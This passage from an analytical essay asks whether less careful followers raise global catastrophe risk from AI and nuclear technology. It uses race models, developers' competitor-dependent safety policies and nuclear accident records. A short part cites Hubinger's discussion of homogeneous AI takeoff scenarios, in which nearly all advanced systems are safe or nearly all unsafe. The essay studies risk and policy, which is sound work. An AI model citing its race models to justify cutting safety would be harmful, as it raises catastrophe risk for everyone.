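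In the example of the leader and the follower, one actor carried out 200 operations at an accident rate of 0.01 per cent and the other carried out 10 at 0.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident was about 3 per cent. If the careless actor carried out the 200 operations and the careful one the 10, the chance would be about 18 per cent. The average of the two actors' accident rates is the same in both cases, so a survey of safety standards that ignores how active each actor is would not reveal the difference in risk.

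Carlsmith does not estimate how strong the correlation is, and he says the effect of such pressures in practice is an empirical question, for AI as for other industries. He also describes how many AI systems could each cause limited harm that adds up to a catastrophe. The total risk would then depend on every developer, not only the least careful one, so bringing the worst one up to standard might not be enough.

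### When actors share a design

The total-risk formula assumes that one accident does not make another more likely. This assumption fails when actors use the same design, because they also share its faults. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened at different airlines, but both involved the same flight-control software that came with the aircraft. Even one actor's operations are rarely independent of each other, because they share managers, staff and equipment.

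Suppose that ten operators each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one is 9.6 per cent, and the probability that all ten have one is practically zero. Now let a share β of each operator's risk come from a design fault that strikes all ten at once. With h as each operator's total risk and N as the number of operators,

P = 1 − (1 − β·h)·(1 − (1 − β)·h)^N

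If the common fault accounts for a fifth of the risk, P falls to 7.9 per cent, but there is a 0.2 per cent chance that all ten fail together. If it accounts for the whole risk, P is only 1 per cent, but any accident happens to all ten. The expected number of accidents is the same in all three cases. A shared design therefore lowers the risk when a single accident is enough to cause a global disaster, but raises it when the worst outcome requires many failures at once, such as a country losing all its reactors in the same week.

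Countries that import a reactor or copy an AI model depend on the precautions of whoever designed it. If most of their risk comes from the design, the designer's mistakes can determine the total risk even when these countries are less careful operators.

Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, thinks the advanced AI systems in use will probably be so alike that nearly all of them will be safe or nearly all unsafe, which makes the safety of the first one critical. A commenter objected that developers may use the same algorithms but train their systems further on different data for different tasks, and that safety could depend on this later training. Hubinger answered that such training matters only up to a point once a system is general enough to do all the tasks. The more safety depends on later training, the more a careless follower can do to make the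 leader's safe design unsafe.

Similar designs also make an accident more informative. Suppose operators share a design that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. The fault would give each operator a 10 per cent chance of an accident every year, and without it there are no accidents. Each operator initially faces a 1 per cent risk a year. After the first accident anywhere, they all know that the fault exists and that their own risk is 10 per cent, so they can stop and repair it. Hubinger doubts that AI developers would respond so sensibly and expects many organisations to copy methods that have already shown safety problems, though he gives no cases in that discussion. The warning also comes too late if the first accident is a global disaster.

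## Does one actor's low standard make the others less careful?

The formula for total risk treats each actor's accident rate as fixed. If a careless follower makes the leader less careful, it raises the total through the leader's accidents as well as its own. In the earlier example, a leader carrying out 200 operations a year added about 2 percentage points of risk, and a follower carrying out 10 added about 1. If pressure from the follower doubled the leader's accident rate, the leader would add about 4 points. That increase of about 2 points would be twice the risk from the follower's own accidents.

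Game theorists have studied this pressure with models of a race in which safety costs speed.

### Why the winner cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is k = x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner then uses its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − η, where η, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. At η = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

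Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)·s to it. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − η)·s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, as long as s is at most Δ/η. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/η, or full safety if Δ/η is greater than 1.

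With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.3. A leader without a rival would choose full safety, so the whole risk comes from the follower's presence, even though the follower never wins. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would have all the accidents, although its safety is 0.6 and the follower's is only 0.3.

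In the published version of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. This is because a larger field is more likely to include a close second. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent, even if the extra teams are by temperament as careful as the first two.

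### How a careless rival changes the best choice

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. State i's expected payoff is

u_i = s_i·P_i + (1 − η)·s_j·P_j

where P_i is its probability of winning and j is its rival. That probability depends on both states' performance through a contest function:

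P_i = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably the better performer wins. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

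These formulas show how a state should respond to a careless rival. A little more safety raises the value of winning, which matters with probability P_i. It also lowers the chance of winning by m·P_i·P_j, and each lost chance costs the state s_i − (1 − η)·s_j, the difference between winning and losing. The state should add safety until the gain equals the cost, which gives

s_i = (1 − η)·s_j + 1/(m·P_j)

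unless this exceeds the maximum of 1. If the rival lowers s_j, the first term falls because a careless rival's victory is worth less to everyone. The second term falls too, because the rival has become faster and more likely to win. Both effects push the careful state towards less safety.

If two equally capable states with m = 5 and η = 0.5 respond to each other in this way, both choose a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20 per cent. If one of them instead sets its safety level at 0.2 regardless of what the other does, the other's best choice falls to about 0.38.

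In a related result, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy if autocracies mind a disaster less. They assume this partly because democracies tend to take more care to reduce casualties in war. The proof holds for any two states that differ in how much they mind a disaster, but it doesn't establish whether autocracies are in fact the less careful ones.

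It is less obvious that the careful state does harm by responding. The table compares three choices for the careful state, with the rival's safety fixed at 0.2.

| Careful state's safety | Its chance of winning | Risk if only the winner can cause a disaster | Risk if both states contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.46 | 22% | 74% | 67% |
| 0.38 | 29% | 75% | 71% |

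If only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, keeping the standard at 0.80 slightly raises the total risk, because the careless rival nearly always wins. The total risk is lowest when the state relaxes its standard to about 0.46, and the state goes below that only because it values its own victory. If both states' technology is dangerous, every cut in safety increases the risk. The common argument that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones therefore depends on whether the careful developer's success would stop the others from causing accidents.

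### When the loser can also cause the disaster

States usually test a new technology several times before anyone wins the race, and the loser's tests can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the winner's safety a weight of γ in overall safety and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Only the winner's safety matters when γ = 1, and both matter equally when γ = 0.5.

A state's own safety now brings a benefit of γ if it wins and 1 − γ if it loses. After a loss, though, the state values a safe outcome at only 1 − η. For two states with an equal chance of winning, the benefit of safety changes by the factor

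γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − η) = 1 − η·(1 − γ)

At an enmity of 0.9, this factor is 1 when only the winner matters and 0.55 when both do. In the second case, each state still loses just as much speed by being safe, but part of the benefit goes to a rival whose success it hardly values. With m = 5 and equal, known capabilities, safety falls from 0.44 to 0.24, and the probability of disaster rises from 56 to 76 per cent. At an enmity of zero, the factor is 1 in both cases because neither state minds who wins.

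The same factor appears in Emery-Xu and colleagues' proof for states that don't know any state's capability, including their own. They also show that risk rises in this way when each state knows only its own capability and enmity is high. For states that know each other's capabilities, they rely on simulations, in which risk also rises. When capabilities differ, the loser tends to be the less capable state, which has usually sacrificed more safety to stay in the race, so giving its safety more weight also lowers the average.

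### Secrecy, publicity and imagined rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck and find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous above a decisiveness of about 6. A state that learns it is far behind can give up, but two states that learn they are nearly level can have a reason to cut corners.

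The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This shows that a rival's imagined lead can speed up a programme as well as a real one, but the number of missiles is little evidence of how carefully either country built them.

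The atomic bomb project is a closer example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for further calculations and tests. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and others remained worried until the first test. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, yet Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. A programme that already has money, staff and a deadline may not become more careful when its rival disappears.

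### Followers that gamble and followers that give up

In the models described so far, a follower becomes more dangerous as it gets closer to the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a partly different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which concerns states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. A follower that has little capability, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower facing a highly hostile leader cuts corners on safety and gambles for an advantage. If that follower catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

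Helping a follower catch up would therefore reduce the risk in this case, but would raise it in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a smaller lead forces the leader to cut its own safety. This difference matters for export controls, which may keep a weak follower out of the race but leave a capable and hostile one just far enough behind to take risks with safety.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can increase risk through risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose a follower will deploy a technology only if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, nobody deploys it, so there are no accidents. If research lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the follower deploys it, and the actual risk rises from zero to 5 per cent. Further research that lowers the chance to 1 per cent reduces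 the actual risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* limits this result to situations in which competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The result gives no reason to withhold safety improvements from an actor that is already operating, but it does mean that forecasts of a safer design's effect should account for new users as well as the lower accident rate. A technology that causes a few more accidents can still leave people better off overall if its benefits are large, but countries that share the danger and none of the benefits are worse off.

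### When a careful leader slows down

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how a leader that slows down rather than cut corners might raise the total risk while a less careful follower keeps racing. The scenario covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from its own programme. The follower starts six months behind, and Gan assumes that it always runs at full speed and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

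He then tests rules that bind only the leader. Under a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows down enough to keep its current danger below a fixed level and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Under a model lag, the leader may use only AI models that have reached a certain age for further research. The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68 per cent. But when the follower is racing, both rules raise the global probability of catastrophe.

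| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Global risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |

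The ceiling and the lag do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most powerful and the follower has time to catch up. A pause at the start does much better because the leader gains safety knowledge while its systems are still relatively weak. Forms of restraint other than these two rules reduce the global risk in the same scenario.

The increase also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent with no rule and no higher with either rule. Gan says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk. Several of his main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that the follower is less careful, so his result is not evidence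 that real followers are.

The scenario is more useful for showing how much it would matter if the follower's standard were low. If both programmes run to the end and the leader takes its longest safe pause, the risk is 94 per cent. If the follower learned safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk would be 62 per cent. If it kept its slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 per cent. If the leader races at full speed instead of pausing, either change lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

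Gan also gives the leader a reason to worry less about a short pause. A follower that copies the leader has less to copy as the gap narrows, and must then rely on its own slower research. If the gap is G, the follower closes a share δ of it each month by copying, and its own research adds a, a leader that stops stays ahead for

ln(1 + δ·G/a)/δ

months. If copying initially supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, this is twice the apparent lead, so a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months. A follower that relies on its own research would catch up sooner.

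### An experiment with pairs of players

These models assume that people respond to a race as the algebra predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Online participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

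Players who chose Unsafe also earned more in each round. They got 2.4 points rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the players shared if they tied. A winner could still lose everything through a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

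The researchers recruited 471 people, and the main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, who chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The results did not support either of the main predictions registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a participant's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was only 10 per cent, at 64 per cent of the time compared with about 56 per cent in the other two groups.

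Imitation was the clearest of the other patterns the researchers found. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if their rival had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34 per cent in one model (p = 0.048) and by 27 per cent in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and only barely. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect went the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

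Even the imitation result is tentative. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect of a rival's unsafe choice was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Those differences matter because two reckless players paired by chance can look as though they are copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

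A larger difference from real races is that a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore shows how people gamble with their own winnings, but it did not test whether they would be more or less careful if the risk endangered everybody. The players, who were risking a £2 prize, also had no regulators or engineers to restrain them and no reputation to protect.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

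Some AI developers' safety policies allow for this pressure. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

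Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

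The clauses are good evidence that developers expect to respond to each other's standards, but they don't show that any developer has had an accident as a result. Writing the conditions down at least lets outsiders check them. OpenAI's requirement to keep its standard above the rival's also prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But if every careful developer adopted such a clause, the least careful developer's standard would become the minimum for all of them.

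The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause fits misuse better than accidents. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to provide it may prevent little harm. But an accident with OpenAI's own model would add to the harm from any accident with the rival's. This is the case in the first table where both states contribute to the risk and every cut in safety adds to it. If a developer relaxes its precautions against accidents because a rival has done so, it needs a further argument, such as a credible plan to make the rival safer by winning.

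### Moving to lax rules or meeting strict ones

Competition can also lower standards when companies can choose where to operate. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the least demanding rules, as shipowners do when they register vessels under flags of convenience. A government that fears losing business may relax its own rules to keep it. Other governments may follow, so one country's low standard can weaken the rules even for companies that never move there.

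A strict country can also raise standards elsewhere if companies want to sell to its people. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). US law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers wanted to keep selling in such a large market, so they learned to meet its limits. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule may support the same rule elsewhere, because it would force competitors to pay too.

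Suppose a company would save $20 million a year by moving to a country with lax rules, and the move would cost the equivalent of $5 million a year. The company will move. But if the strict country bans products that don't meet its rules, and the company earns $30 million a year there, it will comply instead. If maintaining a separate, less safe version for other countries would cost $8 million a year and save only $6 million, the company will sell the safer version everywhere.

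Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the European Union's draft AI law in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy European rules. They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely among large American technology companies whose systems the law would class as high-risk.

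How far this effect reaches depends on what the rule covers. Switching off one feature for European users costs little, so a rule about that feature may change nothing elsewhere. A rule about how a developer trains or tests its main model is more likely to affect every customer, because training a second model for one region would be expensive.

The upward pull on standards is also weaker for accidents that happen before a product is on sale. An exhaust limit applies to the car, not to how the factory makes it. A country can refuse to import an unsafe AI product, but the ban won't stop a foreign developer from losing control of a system during testing unless the country also makes safe development a condition of sale. The threat of losing foreign customers doesn't affect military programmes and state laboratories that sell nothing abroad.

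## What does the record of nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons show?

The formula for total risk and the models of a race assume that followers are less careful. The record of nuclear technology can be used to check whether followers have had more accidents, because more than thirty countries have run power reactors and a government cannot easily hide a destroyed one. The worst reactor accident so far happened in the Soviet Union, which was the first country to connect a nuclear power reactor to its grid.

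### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Chernobyl Accident 1986* that the explosion killed two workers and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within weeks. It also cites a UN scientific committee that attributes some 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal. Other estimates put the eventual death toll in the thousands.

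The fullest official account of the causes is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, by an expert group that advises the agency's director general. It revised the group's 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet experts who put almost all the blame on the operators. The 1992 report gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which graphite slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and produces more heat and steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

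The control rods had a separate flaw that, under certain conditions, could make an emergency shutdown cause a surge in power. Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons, and when a rod was fully raised there were 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. During an emergency shutdown, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing part arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly grew stronger. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

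Those conditions arose during a test of whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The plant should have done this test before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983. The test procedure called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts, but the operators couldn't reach it and went ahead at 200. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which made the void coefficient worse and left the rods in a position from which inserting them would do harm.

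The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The computer that calculated the actual number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought the limit was there to help them spread power evenly, and did not know that breaking it made the reactor unstable. The advisory group isn't certain what started the final surge, but thinks inserting the rods was probably decisive.

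Soviet engineers had known about both flaws for years. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the first RBMK of this size, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A later commission understood that the design was at fault and recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but the people running other RBMK plants never learned the real cause. In late 1983 engineers measured the effect of the rods while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants that it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did.

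A Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted found that the design also violated the Soviet Union's own safety rules, which had been in force for more than ten years. The regulator was not independent and couldn't resist pressure for production. A comparison of published standards, like GAO's comparison of biosafety documents, would not have revealed the problem.

Lack of money or knowledge does not explain it well either. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical remedies, including extra neutron absorbers and a higher minimum number of rods in the core. Some had been proposed years earlier. The problem was Δp in the earlier inequality. The designers apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, so they saw little benefit in the precaution. The operators who could create those conditions had too little information to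 correct them.

The revised report still faults the operators. They changed the test on the spot when it went wrong, and they had earlier run the reactor for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling system blocked. But psychologists who studied the staff found them typical of Soviet nuclear workers, which suggests that the same accident could have happened at another RBMK plant.

According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry endorsed the earlier Soviet account's emphasis on human error while reassuring people at home that such an accident could not happen there. In the same magazine, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed the revised report's account of the cooling water, though he had an obvious interest in moving blame away from the control room.

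### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Failures to pass on a warning also occurred outside the Soviet Union. In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but the company did not send the warning to its customers in time. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island criticised the manufacturer, the operating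 company and the federal regulator.

State secrecy can't explain this in the United States, where the regulator was far more independent than the Soviet one. The two accidents differed most in their outcomes. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and little dangerous material escaped. Chernobyl had no comparable building, although the Soviet commission said there had been too little research to know how much one would have helped.

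American companies and regulators also changed more after their accident than their Soviet counterparts did after Leningrad. They introduced simulators of each plant's control room, wrote new emergency procedures and studied minor incidents more systematically. The Soviet Union could have copied these measures, but the IAEA report found that it had not acted on them by 1986. A latecomer can learn from a leader's accident without having one itself, but only if somebody in its system has the job of doing so.

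In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The flood knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. Japan was a rich democracy that had been running reactors for more than forty years.

A Japanese parliamentary commission reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "man-made". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators did not make the company act. The regulators depended on the industry for expertise, and the main regulatory agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The finding resembles what the IAEA's advisers wrote about the Soviet regulator,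 though it was public within sixteen months of the accident.

### Accident rates by region

Three famous accidents are too few to establish a rate. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at civil and some military nuclear sites since 1946, counting any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars. Most of their statistics use only events costing more than $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported. The table gives their regional counts for 1980 to 2014. The last column, calculated from those counts, allows for chance.

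| Region | Events | Reactor-years | Events per 1,000 reactor-years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 31 | 4,212 | 7.4 | 5.0–10.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1,154 | 4.3 | 1.4–10.1 |
| Asia | 13 | 3,713 | 3.5 | 1.9–6.0 |
| Western Europe | 12 | 4,813 | 2.5 | 1.3–4.4 |

On these figures, North America, which includes the country with the most power reactors, had about three times the accident rate of Western Europe. Eastern Europe's rate is based on five events, so it could be lower than Western Europe's or as high as North America's.

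The American rate is probably inflated. Wheatley and colleagues searched English-language sources, including newspapers and the documents that American utilities file with state commissions. Only 20 per cent of the North American events have a score on the IAEA's accident scale, compared with 74 per cent of the Western European ones. This suggests they found many American events that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The same damage can also cost more in a country with high wages, strict clean-up rules and frequent lawsuits, so more events pass the $20 million threshold.

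In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted accidents by country from Sovacool's earlier list, so their result is not independent of the first one. Up to 2011, the United States had 54 accidents in 3,731 reactor-years (14.5 per 1,000), while the rest of the world had 40 in about 11,000 (3.6 per 1,000). Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or more complete records.

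Their own count of core melts, the most severe kind of reactor accident, suggests that the United States has more recorded accidents because it keeps better records. They found four core melts at power reactors: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The United States had a quarter of the world's reactor-years and 57 per cent of all recorded accidents, but only one of the four core melts. If its true accident rate were four times everyone else's, two or three of them should have happened there. Core melts are much harder to leave out of a list than minor accidents, but four cases are too few to settle the matter.

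The list is also incomplete for the Soviet Union. It includes only one accident in Ukraine, although the IAEA report describes both a fuel failure at Chernobyl Unit 1 in 1982 and the 1986 disaster.

India stands out in Rose and Sweeting's table, although they say that no country except the United States does. It had seven accidents in 357 reactor-years, or about 20 per 1,000, which is higher than the American rate. At the average rate for countries other than the United States, it would have been expected to have one or two, and the chance of seven or more would be about 1 in 2,400. One possible reason is that after its nuclear test in 1974, India had to build most of its reactors with little foreign help, so it could not import experience as easily as other latecomers. Another is that one of the papers behind the list is a study of nuclear power in Asia, and its author may have searched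 harder for accidents there. But the same list has no accidents for South Korea and Taiwan, which had 567 reactor-years between them. India's accident rate is the figure in the reactor data that comes closest to supporting Danzig's view of followers.

### Frequency, cost and experience

Counting accidents also says little about how much harm they do. In the data of Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents. They describe the costs of accidents since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an accident costing more than u will cost more than x is

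(x/u)^(−α)

with α at about 0.55. Whatever size one starts from, about 28 per cent of the accidents above that size are at least ten times as costly. When α is below 1 the average cost has no finite value unless something sets an upper limit, so the largest accident dominates any total.

Asia had fewer than half as many accidents per reactor-year as North America but by far the largest losses, nearly all of them in Japan. Dollar costs are a biased measure of severity. A disaster in a poorer country costs less partly because property and lost output there are worth less. The database lists Fukushima at $166 billion and Chernobyl at $32 billion, although Chernobyl released about three times as much radiation by a crude measure that counts all kinds of radioactivity equally.

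Accidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues find no further decline distinguishable from chance since the late 1980s. The median cost of an accident fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. This may be because better safety practices prevent ordinary failures more reliably than rare chains of failures. Better reporting of small accidents would also lower the median.

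Rose and Sweeting tested directly whether operators learn. In their basic model the accident rate after N reactor-years of experience worldwide is

e(N) = α·exp(−β·N)

where β is the speed of learning and α is now the initial accident rate. On Sovacool's list, each additional 1,000 reactor-years lowered the rate by about 5 per cent. It fell from 10 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, while total experience grew more than 150-fold. On a shorter list from the Guardian newspaper, with only 16 accidents, they found no significant learning. Both tests pool the whole world's experience, so they don't reveal how quickly a new operator improves or how far it benefits from others' mistakes.

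The evidence that newer designs are safer comes mostly from calculations in which engineers list the ways a reactor could fail and multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to each failure. The OECD's *Comparing nuclear accident risks with those from other energy sources* uses such estimates to compare reactor generations. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that the frequency of core damage in the United States fell fivefold between 1992 and 2005. Wheatley and colleagues studied mostly second-generation reactors and left the effects of reactor type and regulation to future research.

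Such calculations have underestimated the risk for the world as a whole. A 1975 American study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that rate had applied worldwide, the probability of four or more core melts by 2011 would have been less than 1 per cent. But the study was about American reactors, and their single core melt in 3,731 reactor-years is not enough to refute its estimate.

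### Too few core melts to judge newcomers

Four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years is a rate of about one per 3,700 reactor-years, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Rose and Sweeting counted the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one accident because they had a common cause. Counting them separately would raise the rate by half.

None of the four core melts happened in a developing country, but these countries had too little operating experience for this to be strong evidence that their reactors were safe. By 2011 India, China, Argentina, South Africa, Pakistan, Brazil and Mexico had accumulated about 736 reactor-years, or 5 per cent of the world's total. At the world's average rate, the expected number of core melts in these countries was 0.2, and the chance of none was 82 per cent. If their rate had been five times the average,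 the chance of none would still have been 37 per cent.

The evidence has since become somewhat more favourable to these seven countries. China has built dozens of reactors, and the seven together have added roughly 1,100 reactor-years without a core melt. If their core-melt rate were five times the average, the chance of such a clean record would now be less than one in five. A rate twice the average would still be almost impossible to detect.

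In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a summary of their work with 216 events, gives the same chance over 60 to 150 years. If accidents of this size are so rare, regulators cannot wait for better statistics and will have to judge new operators by their practices and minor incidents.

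### Sagan and Waltz on new nuclear states

The same question applies to nuclear weapons, but there is even less data. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagree about what happens when more states acquire these weapons. Most of their debate concerns deliberate war, but part of it is about accidents.

Waltz expects new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they have "every incentive to do so". A warhead that went off in another country by mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. He points out that all the existing nuclear powers began with crude weapons and bitter enemies, and all kept control of their weapons. He also attributes the expectation that Third World countries will do worse to contempt for them, an objection close to Gusterson's.

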